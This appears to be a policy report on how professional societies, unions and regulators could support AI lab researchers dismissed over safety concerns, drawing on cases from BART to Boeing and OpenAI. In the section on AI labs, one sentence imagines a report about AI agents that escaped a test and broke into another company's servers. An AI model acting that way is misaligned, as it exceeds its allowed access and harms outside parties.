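The AAUP urges people to find out about conditions at these universities before accepting jobs there. It leaves the decision to them, though some members think they have a duty to refuse. An engineering society worried about antitrust law could copy this approach, because informing members about an employer is probably much safer than organising a boycott.

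The AAUP put Louisiana State University on the list in 2012, after investigating its treatment of two professors, one of them the levee scientist Ivor van Heerden. His position was close to that of an AI safety researcher, since he was a technical expert who had publicly criticised work that was supposed to keep people safe. The AAUP published its report in July 2011 and a supplementary one in 2015. The university has now been under censure for 14 years, so it can evidently tolerate the sanction.

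To get off the AAUP's censure list, a university normally has to change its practices. The association's committee on academic freedom and tenure then recommends removal, and the Council votes. Bastyr University was listed after dismissing three faculty members in 2005. Inside Higher Ed reported that it stayed on the list for more than a decade, until it made changes that satisfied the committee. The EDU Ledger's *AAUP Censures Two Schools, Sanctions Another* covers the 2019 censures of St. Edward's University in Texas and Nunez Community College in Louisiana. By July 2026, St. Edward's had come off the list, but Nunez was still on it.

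The AAUP says many administrations have left its censure list after improving. The totals are consistent with slow turnover. The list had 56 names in 2017, according to The EDU Ledger's *AAUP Adds 2 Institutions, Removes 2 From Censure List*. The AAUP has since added at least nine, but the total has risen by only three, to 59, so at least six must have come off. Still, 28 of the 59 have been there since 1999 or earlier, and the oldest entry, Frank Phillips College in Texas, dates from 1969.

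These figures don't show how much censure changes conduct. The list leaves out every university that reformed and any that settled with a professor because it feared an investigation, so it understates the AAUP's effectiveness. But Bastyr might have revised its rules during those ten years anyway. A proper test would compare censured universities with similar ones that the AAUP had left alone.

The main weakness is that an employer can ignore the AAUP. Spartanburg Community College did so after the AAUP put it on a separate list, for colleges that give faculty too little say in academic government. A spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the college "does not recognize the AAUP". Censure is also slow. If a university takes ten years to change its rules, later professors may benefit, but the person it dismissed will have had to find another career. The AAUP's advice service and its fund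 for professors in trouble, which Unger held up as examples to IEEE, probably do more for that person than censure does.

### SPEEA and the two Boeing engineers

The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) is a union, not a professional society as its name suggests. In 2024 it represented more than 19,000 engineers, scientists, pilots and technical workers at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Federal labour law obliges these companies to bargain with SPEEA over pay and conditions. They must also generally give it the documents it needs to contest an action against a member. If a company refuses, SPEEA can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law at private companies.

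In April 2024, SPEEA backed two Boeing engineers who also represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets selected Boeing employees certify some of the company's work on the agency's behalf. According to SPEEA (2024), the two insisted in 2022 that new FAA guidance required Boeing to redo an analysis of the computer networks on its 777 and 787 aircraft, using different assumptions. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The FAA supported the engineers, and after nearly six months of argument, Boeing redid the analysis.

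At their next performance reviews, the two engineers received identical negative evaluations. Boeing uses these reviews to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. SPEEA met Boeing's labour relations staff several times to try to get the evaluations changed. It says the engineers' manager admitted rating them poorly at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had to resubmit their work. Boeing still refused to change the evaluations, and one of the engineers left.

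The other filed a formal complaint inside the company. Because he alleged interference with someone acting for the FAA, Boeing had to send the FAA a report. With a SPEEA representative present, officials told him that his complaint met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation, and that they were closing his case. SPEEA wanted the report so it could appeal his evaluation. Boeing refused to provide it, and SPEEA filed its charge on 18 April.

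Boeing said it had "zero tolerance for retaliation" and had found the allegations "unsubstantiated", according to Bloomberg (2024) and The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*. The company said it was looking into SPEEA's requests, but that giving the report to anyone outside the FAA would be "a departure from our standard practice". Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA was investigating the union's claims.

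Identical reviews are suspicious, but one manager might write the same thing about two people who had done the same work. The manager's admission would be much stronger evidence, but SPEEA is the only source for it. The report to the FAA might have settled the matter, which is presumably why SPEEA wanted it.

Neither side seems to have announced how the charge ended. Even if SPEEA won, the immediate result would have been a document. The charge did not ask the NLRB to decide whether Boeing had punished the engineers for insisting on the analysis. Labour law mainly protects people who organise or act together at work. In another SPEEA case, a judge found that Boeing had illegally retaliated against seven instructor pilots for their union activity. Jotup's *SPEEA Wins Reinstatement for Seven Boeing Pilots in Labor Case* reports that SPEEA also won back their jobs, which no engineering society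 has done for anyone in the cases described so far.

SPEEA could still help the two engineers in ways that IEEE could not help Virginia Edgerton. It could make Boeing's managers meet with it, sit beside a member while the managers explained their decision, and claim a legal right to the evidence. Boeing's refusal to provide that evidence shows how long an employer can delay even when the union has a right to it. SPEEA filed its charge about two years after the argument began, and by then it could help only one of the two engineers.

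### Professional Engineers Ontario

Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) licenses and disciplines engineers in Canada's most populous province under Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990). Its penalties resemble those of American state boards. It can fine engineers, impose conditions on their licences, or suspend or revoke those licences. Firms that offer engineering services to the public also need a certificate from PEO, which can discipline the firms as well as their engineers.

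If a licensed engineer tells Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) that a manager has overruled her on a question of safety, much of its guidance is about what she must do herself. Under the rules in PEO's *Professional Misconduct*, she commits misconduct, and so risks her licence, if she fails to correct or report a situation she believes may endanger the public. If a "non-technical authority" overrules her judgment on work she is responsible for, she must also clearly explain the likely consequences to her employer.

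Professional Engineers Ontario's guideline *Professional Engineering Practice* (2020) sets out steps for an engineer with a safety concern. She should make sure the danger is real, collect her evidence, tell her employer and check later whether it has acted. She may ask an independent engineer for a second opinion, preferably someone inside the company, to protect the company's secrets. If her employer doesn't act and the danger is serious, she should go further up the management chain.

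If that fails too, she may have a duty to warn an outside authority, such as a ministry or another regulator. The guideline suggests she decide by asking whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether it could cause serious injury or death, and whether it is imminent. These questions come from a Canadian Supreme Court case about lawyer-client confidentiality. They fit a building about to collapse on its tenants better than an AI model that might help a stranger make a weapon next year, because the model puts no identifiable group in imminent danger.

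PEO does not expect an engineer to win the argument. Whang (2021), who worked on PEO's guidelines, writes in *The Practitioner's Duty to Explain Consequences* that engineers have to explain the consequences to their clients but have no obligation to change their minds. In Whang's example, an engineer specifies galvanised steel for a swimming pool enclosure because ordinary steel could corrode and fail. The client wants ordinary steel because it is cheaper, but changes its mind after she calmly explains the consequences, without threatening to resign or go to the authorities. If the client had refused, she would have gone to her own managers, who would probably have called their lawyer and insurer.

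Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) used to offer more help. The 2019 edition of its guideline, *Professional Engineering Practice*, had a section that warned that whistleblowing was "a risky proposition" and invited engineers to contact PEO for advice on dealing with an "uncooperative or willfully negligent" employer. In the 2020 edition, PEO replaced that section with the one on the duty to warn and left out the invitation. Whang explains that PEO removed the word "whistleblowing" because engineers have no duty to blow the whistle. PEO staff still answer questions about the guidelines by e-mail.

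In *How Practitioners Can Prevent Conflicting Obligations*, Vera (2018) writes that engineers phoned PEO "all too often" for advice about contracts that clashed with their legal duties. Vera, then PEO's manager of standards and practice, suggests that an engineer in an unresolved disagreement propose a technical review by another engineer. Better still, the contract could require such a review from the start. A review would also help an AI researcher if her company agreed to it before knowing the test results.

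PEO can take action if the engineer's report implicates someone it regulates. According to Engineers Canada's *The duty to report* (2025), a regulator that receives a report will probably investigate the registered engineer's alleged misconduct. In Ontario, one committee considers the complaint and can send it to another for a formal hearing. But the person who overruled the engineer may be an unlicensed manager, whose decision PEO's disciplinary process does not cover. The guideline also has no provision for reinstating the engineer or paying her wages.

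Gerald Catt, a licensed engineer, found PEO slow to act even on a problem clearly within its remit. Other people had used his professional seal without permission to get dozens of buildings approved. Catt was reporting a danger to the public and wanted his regulator to act, though he was not an employee whose manager had overruled him. According to The Voice (2020), PEO opened an investigation only after the chief executive of the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE) spoke to PEO's registrar. OSPE, a voluntary society separate from PEO, also arranged a free legal consultation for Catt.

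The Voice is the magazine of the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE), which had been pressing PEO to reform for years, so this account is partisan. But PEO's governing council had its own worries and commissioned a review from the Professional Standards Authority (2019), a British body that oversees regulators. According to OSPE, people inside and outside PEO were concerned that it was not focusing enough on protecting the public.

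OSPE has since found a way to help engineers who lose their jobs. Its members automatically receive professional insurance that has been extended to whistleblowers, according to *Whistle-Blower Coverage* (2023), a leaflet from OSPE's insurance broker, BMS. Up to set limits, the policy covers legal advice, replaces lost income after a dismissal and pays a company to help the engineer find new work. IEEE's support fund was meant to provide similar help before IEEE's lawyers stopped it. The leaflet also quotes PEO's offer to advise engineers with uncooperative employers, although PEO had dropped that offer more than two years earlier.

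British Columbia protects engineers' jobs more directly. The Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Duty to Report and Reprisal Protection* (2022) explains that, under the province's law on regulated professions, registered professionals must report another registrant whose work might pose a risk of significant harm to the public or the environment. Nobody may dismiss, suspend, intimidate or penalise them for doing so. They can report reprisals to their regulator or to the Superintendent's office, which supervises the regulators.

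This law combines a professional duty with a ban on retaliation that also binds employers, which none of the three American codes can do. But the duty covers only reports about registered professionals, so the law would probably not protect a researcher who reported an unlicensed manager for releasing a dangerous model.

Ontario has a much stronger remedy in securities law. According to the law firm Cassels, a court there awarded more than $5.3 million to an executive whose employer dismissed him for raising compliance concerns. The sum was double what he would have earned between his dismissal and the judgment. He won it under a statute that bans reprisals and sets the compensation, and he did not need a professional regulator's help.

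### Confidential reports on structural safety

CROSS, now short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, tries to learn from dangers without getting involved in disputes about them. It began in Britain in 2005 and, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers, was modeled on the confidential reporting system that NASA designed for American aviation. An engineer describes a failure or near miss, experts add comments, and CROSS publishes the lessons without naming the engineer.

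CROSS cannot compel anyone. It depends on engineers trusting it with their names and on the profession respecting its experts. In July 2025, Britain's Building Safety Regulator chose CROSS to run voluntary reporting on structural and fire dangers until at least 2028, the Institution of Structural Engineers announced. The American Society of Civil Engineers' structural institute runs a US version, described in Building Design + Construction's *ASCE group unveils structural safety database* (2019), and anyone can read its reports for free.

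A British warning about school roofs shows the value and limits of such a scheme. In 2019, after the roof of a primary school had collapsed, the committee that worked alongside CROSS issued an alert about planks made of a lightweight concrete. Engineers and building owners across the country could then check their own buildings for the same planks. But the committee could not close schools itself, and it was 2023 before the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings that contained the planks.

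The Institution of Structural Engineers considers CROSS very effective at improving practice, but it is not a neutral judge. The effect is also difficult to measure, because nobody can count the collapses that a published report prevented. A large number of reports could mean either that engineers trust the scheme or that buildings are getting worse.

CROSS can do almost nothing for someone who has already lost her job. The Institution of Structural Engineers explains that CROSS "does not apportion blame", is not a regulator and cannot intervene in particular projects. It would not investigate why she was dismissed or make a finding that she could show to a court or a new employer. CROSS advises anyone worried about an immediate danger to tell the organisation concerned and their line manager first, and then the appropriate regulator. Its confidentiality may protect her before she is dismissed,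 since a manager who doesn't know who reported a problem can't easily punish her for it. She might also report a danger to CROSS that she would never have risked raising under her own name.

### Which conditions hold at AI labs

No union appears to bargain for the research staff of any leading American AI lab, and the public accounts of the OpenAI dismissals don't mention one. If the three researchers had belonged to a recognised union, it could have demanded documents from OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI would probably have objected that they contained trade secrets, and the two sides might have spent months arguing about what to black out. A union would also leave out supervisors, whom American labour law doesn't protect, and a senior safety researcher may well be one.

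Staff at these labs don't need a licence either. Ontario's law could in principle apply to some of them if they worked there. Under the PEO guideline, evaluating something is engineering if the work safeguards life, health or other public interests and requires engineering principles. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is evaluation that safeguards the public, but lawyers could argue at length about whether it requires engineering principles. PEO also reserves the title "engineer" for licence holders and suggests that companies rename unlicensed software engineers "software developers", so an AI company could comply by changing job titles without changing the work.

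The AI industry has only part of a shared standard. Boeing's engineers won their technical argument because the FAA had issued guidance that applied to every manufacturer, and the FAA could tell Boeing that its engineers had read the guidance correctly. California's SB 53 instead lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework. A researcher can point out that her company has broken its framework, but she has no common rule to cite if the framework is weak.

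The AAUP avoids much of this difficulty because its standard mostly covers how universities treat people. Its investigators can find that a university dismissed a professor without a fair hearing even if they know nothing about the professor's subject. An AI society could apply the same kind of standard without deciding whether a model was safe. The closest existing equivalent is the four principles in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. But AI employees wrote those principles for their employers to accept, whereas the colleges' own association approved the AAUP's statement.

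There are far fewer AI labs than universities. A professor who avoids all 59 censured administrations still has thousands of American colleges to choose from. A researcher who avoided two or three leading AI labs would give up a large share of the best jobs in her field, so fewer people would be willing to do it. Those who did would have more effect, because the labs compete for the same small group of specialists and would notice if even a few turned down offers.

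Having so few employers mostly hurts a dismissed researcher, because the blacklisting that many respondents to the Movchan survey feared is easier when a handful of companies do most of the hiring.

The small number of labs would also make a scheme like CROSS harder to run. Britain has so many buildings that a report about a cracked beam need not identify the site or the engineer. If an AI scheme had published a report in July 2026 about agents that escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, most readers would have recognised OpenAI, and OpenAI could have guessed which few employees knew the details. The scheme could wait until it had similar reports from several labs and publish them together, but new models appear every few months, so by then the labs might have replaced the models described.

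## What the cases share, and the powers a society would need

Professional bodies have tried most of the obvious ways to help an engineer who loses her job over a safety concern, but they have tried few of these ways more than once or twice. The table lists the main cases, with one from a union for comparison.

| Case | When help came | What form it took | What it cost the body | What the person got |
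|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART engineers, 1972 | CSPE: just before the dismissals; IEEE: 34 months after | An inquiry; a court brief | Volunteers' time; lawyers' fees; $2,250 in awards | A reported $75,000 settlement |
| Walter Elden, 1974 | Never | IEEE declined his complaint | Nothing | Nothing |
| Virginia Edgerton, 1977 | About a year after | Published findings | Mostly volunteers' time | Vindication, but no job |
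| Salvador Castro, 1996 | A year or more after | The promise of a court brief | Some lawyers' time | No brief, as far as anyone recorded |
| David Monts, 1996 | More than three years after | A donation, then a late brief from NSPE | $100 and the cost of the brief | A lost case that cost him over $140,000 |
| Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, 2020–21 | Eleven days after Mitchell's dismissal | FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship | One sponsor's fee | Public support, but no job |
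| Two Boeing engineers, 2022–24 | While both still worked there | Their union met managers and filed a charge | Union staff's time | Unchanged reviews; one left |
| Three OpenAI researchers, 2026 | No society had announced any by early December | None | Nothing | Nothing |

No engineering society got anyone's job back in these cases. The BART engineers had the best outcome, but their money came from their own lawsuit, and it is unclear whether IEEE's brief helped.

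The help cost the societies little. Apart from two court briefs, they gave mostly volunteers' time, and Monts alone spent more than any society is known to have spent on a single case. The help also usually came late. Someone who has just lost her salary needs help within weeks, but IEEE took 34 months to file its brief for the BART engineers. FAccT's committee could act in eleven days because it didn't try to establish who was right. CSPE and the Boeing union started helping while the engineers still had jobs, but neither could change the employer's mind.

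Being right about the danger did not get anyone rehired. After the dismissals, a BART train ran off the end of the line at Fremont, and the FDA forced a recall of the respirator Castro had criticised.

People inside technology companies seem to have had more effect on their employers, according to a 2026 review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports and campaigns for AI whistleblowers. AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve people who gave their names, including Gebru, and 16 are anonymous reports to journalists. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in each case. But AIWI used public sources and did not contact the companies. Cases that led nowhere are also less likely to become public, so the review can't show how often speaking up works.

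Three of the six people in these cases went on to found organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. Half of the six are known to have had legal support.

Other scientific and engineering societies have been no more active than IEEE and ACM. In 1980, Chalk, Frankel and Chafer surveyed the societies affiliated with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and found that they rarely enforced their codes. Two decades later, many scientific societies had added training and other activities to promote honest research, but had no rigorous way to tell whether these worked.

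### Six powers and who could grant them

A society that wanted to do better would need some or all of these powers:

| Power | Who could grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to an employer's confidential records | The employer, by contract, or a legislature |
| Legal status as a recipient of safety reports | A legislature |
| Published findings against employers | The society's own board |
| Control over conferences and sponsorship | The society's board or a conference committee |
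| Licensing | State legislatures |
| A defence fund | The society's own board |

IEEE and ACM could therefore publish findings, refuse sponsors and pay for lawyers without anyone's permission. To get the other three powers, they would have to persuade a legislature or the AI companies.

### Access to the evidence

The OpenAI dispute depends on an investigation file, access logs and messages that no society could make the company hand over. A legislature could let a society demand such records, as courts can. But few legislators would give that power to a private organisation, especially one whose members work for the company's competitors.

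A contract is more realistic. An AI company could agree in advance to let an outside panel read the file whenever it dismisses a safety employee for misusing information. The panel's members would promise to keep the company's secrets and publish only their conclusions. They might report that the employee broke a written rule but that the company had ignored the same offence by others.

In 2017 Elden and colleagues made IEEE a similar proposal. They wanted independent technical and ethical experts to hear both sides of a dispute, and IEEE to offer mediation or arbitration if that failed. They hoped to settle disputes before anyone had to blow the whistle. The experts would have had no right to see documents, so an employer could have taken part and still withheld any that hurt its case.

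A panel that could read the file would benefit a company with good reasons for a dismissal, but one with bad reasons would probably either never sign or find a reason to withdraw.

The White House accord of September 2026 might be a place to start, since the outside auditors and evaluators it calls for could also review dismissals of safety staff. But the accord is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words, and Koch objects that companies under a voluntary system share what they want and hide the rest. A contract between the company and its employees would be stronger, because a dismissed researcher could sue if the company refused to show the panel the file.

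### Legal status as a recipient of reports

A legislature could add a professional body to its list of recipients for protected disclosures, as British ministers can, but AI companies would probably oppose this. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

The society would also have to do more than accept reports. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good practice, makes separate recommendations on where people may report and on what the agencies that receive reports must do. A society listed as a place to report would presumably have similar duties, such as protecting people's names and replying by a deadline. Volunteers who meet a few times a year could not carry out these duties.

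Companies might also try to obtain the reports. In a lawsuit, a company can seek documents from people outside the case, and AIWI writes that OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it. The law normally protects a client's confidential conversations with her lawyer from such demands, but it gives no general protection to what she tells an ethics committee. A society would therefore be wise to have lawyers take the first call, something IEEE's hotline never did.

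### Findings against an employer

IEEE's directors can already publish a finding that an employer treated an engineer badly, as they did for Edgerton. In a 2023 essay, Elden writes that IEEE resumed ethical advice and support in 2022, but he also accuses its board of refusing to implement them. He names no one IEEE had helped since Castro.

Societies that publish criticism of companies have reason to fear lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) best explains the risk.

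The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote boiler safety standards that 46 states had adopted. A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the standards required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water is low. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel then began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

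John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the standards. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped write a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply saying that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the standard.

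ASME investigated in 1974, after the Wall Street Journal wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles. Its committee did not discover that James had helped with the letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role came out the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

The justices held, six to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law because the two men had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for ASME. ASME was liable whether or not it had approved of their actions or stood to gain from them. Antitrust law triples damages, and the dispute eventually cost ASME $4.74 million. IEEE, which saw the danger to itself, had filed a brief supporting ASME.

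An inquiry into an AI company could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an IEEE panel finds that a lab dismissed a researcher to hide an unsafe model. The panel's chair works for a competing lab, whose sales staff show the finding to customers. If the chair distorted the finding to help his employer, IEEE could be liable even if its directors suspected nothing. The panel might also have to rely on what people chose to tell it, as the volunteers in ASME's own inquiry did.

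IEEE could reduce this risk by keeping competitors' employees off the panel and by limiting the finding to how the lab treated the researcher. A finding that she had no chance to answer the charges might embarrass the lab but would not give customers a reason to buy another model.

The remaining risk is the one that worried ACM's lawyers: defamation, broadly a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The justices in the ASME case noted that an organisation is generally liable for this too if the speaker appeared to have its authority. A society can protect itself fairly well by sticking to documents, separating facts from opinions and showing the employer a draft. Edgerton's investigators took one of these precautions by giving city officials a chance to contradict her. But even a society that wins a defamation case may have to pay its own lawyers, and an AI company can afford to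 keep a case going for years.

### Conferences, boycotts and antitrust law

FAccT's decision to refuse Google's money had little effect on Google. It might have had more if other AI conferences had also refused, or if ACM had asked its members not to work at Google. NSPE's defeat in 1978 shows why organising either would be legally risky for a society.

NSPE's code at the time forbade engineers to give a client any price that could be compared with other engineers' prices until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on a price first, the engineer had to withdraw. NSPE defended the rule on safety grounds, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work.

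The trial judge never examined whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Judges in an antitrust case ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether the public would be better off with less of it, because Congress has already settled that question. The justices called NSPE's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the law. An industry that thinks it needs an exception must ask Congress for one.

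The justices also upheld an order forbidding NSPE to publish any opinion implying that competitive bidding was unethical. NSPE argued that the order violated its freedom of speech, but the justices thought it a reasonable way to undo the effects of an illegal agreement. A society that organised a boycott might therefore lose some of its freedom to comment on the subject afterwards.

NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article by two lawyers, notes that the principle is still in force. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in 2021 when it rejected limits on education-related benefits for college athletes. The colleges had argued that they needed the limits to preserve amateur sport.

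If AI researchers agreed not to work for a lab that had punished a whistleblower, they would reduce competition for that lab's jobs. A court might well treat their agreement like NSPE's rule, and the researchers could not defend it by proving that the lab was dangerous. Antitrust law exempts much of what unions do, but professional societies have no such exemption.

A good deal remains legal under antitrust law. The justices accepted that ethical norms may regulate and even promote competition, so a society can keep its code. They also noted that the law does not cover individual decisions, such as a buyer's choice to put quality before price. By the same reasoning, a researcher should be safe if she reads a society's finding and decides on her own to turn down a job. FAccT was probably safe too, since its committee decided only who would sponsor its own event. If ten conferences agreed to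 refuse the same company, the company would have a stronger case.

### A licence to say no

Licences would help AI staff only if a state also required a licensed engineer to approve each model's release. The main obstacle is that engineers have worked without licences for so long. Paul Spinden, a former judge, estimates in a law review article that Elden quotes that around 80 per cent of American engineers don't seek a licence. Spinden led the state's case against the engineers held responsible for the 1981 collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people.

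Spinden finds the industrial exemption hard to justify. No state lets doctors or lawyers practise without a licence just because they work for a company, and he suspects that the exemption owes more to industry's political power than to concern for the public. He has a point about consistency, although a doctor who works for a company still treats individual patients, while an engineer at a manufacturer usually doesn't serve individual clients.

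Licensing would also come too late for researchers already in dispute with their employers, because a legislature would first have to define which work requires a license, and someone would have to write the exam.

### What a defence fund could afford

Money would help a dismissed engineer sooner than any of the other powers. Lawyers' fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, AIWI's guide to sources of help. With that range and a few assumptions, we can estimate what a small levy on IEEE's members would buy.

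| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 500,000 | IEEE's membership in 2025 |
| Levy | $1 a year each | Assumption |
| Income | $500,000 | If everyone pays |
| Staff, insurance and checking applications | $100,000 | Assumption |
| Left for cases each year | $400,000 | |
| Lawyers' fees for each case | $20,000 to $200,000 | AIWI's range |
| Living costs for each case | $60,000 | Assumption: six months at $10,000 |

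If the fund paid only for lawyers, it could take on either 20 cheap cases or two expensive ones each year. If it also paid living costs, it could take on five cheap cases a year, or three expensive ones every two years.

Even the top of AIWI's range may be too low for a legal case against a leading AI lab. Monts's $140,000 would be worth well over $200,000 today, and his case ended without a trial. If we also assume that a case that goes to trial costs $500,000, the fund could pay for only four such cases over five years. If the three OpenAI researchers each had a separate case costing $200,000, those cases alone could use up more than a year of the fund's money.

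The fund might recover some of its money, because SB 53 lets a judge order a company that loses to pay the employee's lawyers. If half of the fund's clients won and repaid everything, an expensive case would cost the fund $100,000 on average and it could take on four a year instead of two, not counting living costs. But the repayments might arrive years later, so the fund would need savings to begin with.

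IEEE can do this for $1 a member because it is so large. The same levy would raise about $103,000 for ACM, and running the fund would use nearly all of it. NSPE would need more than $26 from each member to match IEEE's income. A voluntary levy would raise much less. If only one IEEE member in ten paid, each would have to give $10 to raise the same amount.

Members outside the United States might reasonably object to paying for American lawsuits. IEEE could let them use the fund in their own countries, though it would then need lawyers who knew several legal systems. Other members might object to helping someone who turned out to have broken her employer's rules. IEEE would have to decide whom to help on incomplete evidence, as any lawyer does when taking a case, and it would sometimes be wrong.

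A fund this size could not make up for lost shares. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85 per cent of his family's wealth, when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024. The levy would take four years to raise that much. The fund would help people who can't afford to sue, but it would do little for those who stay silent because they have too much to lose.

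Charity law is a smaller problem than IEEE's lawyers feared in 1996. IEEE could lower the risk to its tax exemption by opening the fund to non-members and having people unconnected to the applicants choose recipients by published criteria. Or it could give the money to an organisation that already runs such a fund.

### Members who are also employers

A society with all these powers might still be reluctant to use them against the companies its members run or work for. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1978 that some NSPE members were chief executives or principals of the country's largest engineering firms. James was an ASME volunteer while he was vice-president of a company, and he used his ASME position to benefit that company.

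Elden traces the problem in IEEE to 1912, when a New York court allowed business members to sit on the board of one of its predecessors. He believes they and their successors put business first for the next 111 years. That is too sweeping, since IEEE filed the BART brief and backed Edgerton.

Money adds to the pressure, at least at ACM, which sells publishing licences to companies. Even without a threat, ACM's staff could see that a public finding against one of those companies might cost ACM money. Its ethics committee, made up mostly of academics, is less exposed. IEEE has the advantage that a $1 levy would come from individual members, so a company could not stop it by withdrawing a sponsorship.

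In 2017 Elden and colleagues recommended that IEEE's ethics committees have a balance of executives and employees. They also wanted IEEE to remind its directors that their first loyalty is to the members' good, not to their employers. Balance alone would not have stopped James. A stricter rule would exclude anyone who works for the company in question or a competitor, or who owns shares in either. For a case at a leading AI lab, that would rule out many of the best-informed people, and the panel would have to rely on academics, retired engineers and staff of independent evaluators. Some of them have also worked with the labs or taken their money, and would need to disclose those ties.

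### A new body or the existing groups

Elden concluded that engineers should start again, and proposed a Society of Professional Engineers and Technologists free of business members' control. A similar society for AI staff could bar managers from holding office, write a code that covers model testing and set its own priorities. But it would start with no money, reputation or conferences, and would have to persuade people to join a body their employers might dislike.

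AI staff can already get much of the practical help elsewhere. AIWI lists three organisations that give grants and free legal advice to AI whistleblowers:

- LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) specialises in AI safety. It pays for lawyers and other costs of legal proceedings in the United States, but not for living expenses.
- Psst.org can also pay for living costs, mental health care, security and help with finding a new career. It stores workers' concerns in what it calls "The Safe" and looks for others who have raised similar ones, so that they can come forward together.
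- The Signals Network has helped whistleblowers in several industries since 2017 and covers a similar range of costs.

All three groups will talk to people who haven't yet disclosed anything, anonymously at first if the person wishes, and lawyer-client confidentiality protects the conversations. None of the societies offers this. An engineer at an AI lab who has found a danger would do better to call one of these groups before looking up her society's procedures.

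The groups choose their cases individually and may turn anyone down. AIWI warns that The Signals Network does not cover long-term living expenses. The groups also exist to support whistleblowers, which limits what they can do for a whistleblower's reputation. If Psst.org announced that a client had behaved properly, her next employer would expect it to defend her. A finding by a body that also disciplines engineers, and sometimes rejects their claims, would be more credible.

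A society could therefore concentrate on impartial findings and leave legal help to the specialists. If IEEE gave its $400,000 a year to the existing funds, it would not have to hire its own lawyers or judge a dispute in which it was paying one side. That would avoid the conflict of roles that has troubled its conduct committee since 1978.

The whistleblower groups' proposals from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about laws and company policies, not turning AI research into a profession. One campaign asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI Companies* argues that employees could then compare their protections, and companies would compete to improve them. The campaign's supporters add that publishing these policies would not replace legal protection or independent help.

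If companies published their policies, a society could also judge a dismissal against them, as the AAUP judges dismissals at universities against its own standard. California's courts won't enforce a company's internal policy through a public-policy claim, but a society could still report that the company had broken it. The society would need only the employee's account, the published policy and an answer from the company.

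Even this modest work would be expensive for a new society of AI staff. With 5,000 members, it would have to charge each one $100 a year to raise what IEEE could raise with $1 per member. It might be worth starting anyway if IEEE and ACM continued to refuse disputes with employers, because AI staff would then have nobody to make an impartial finding about a dismissal. But a single vote by IEEE's directors would be quicker, and IEEE's bylaws already allow them to publish the result.
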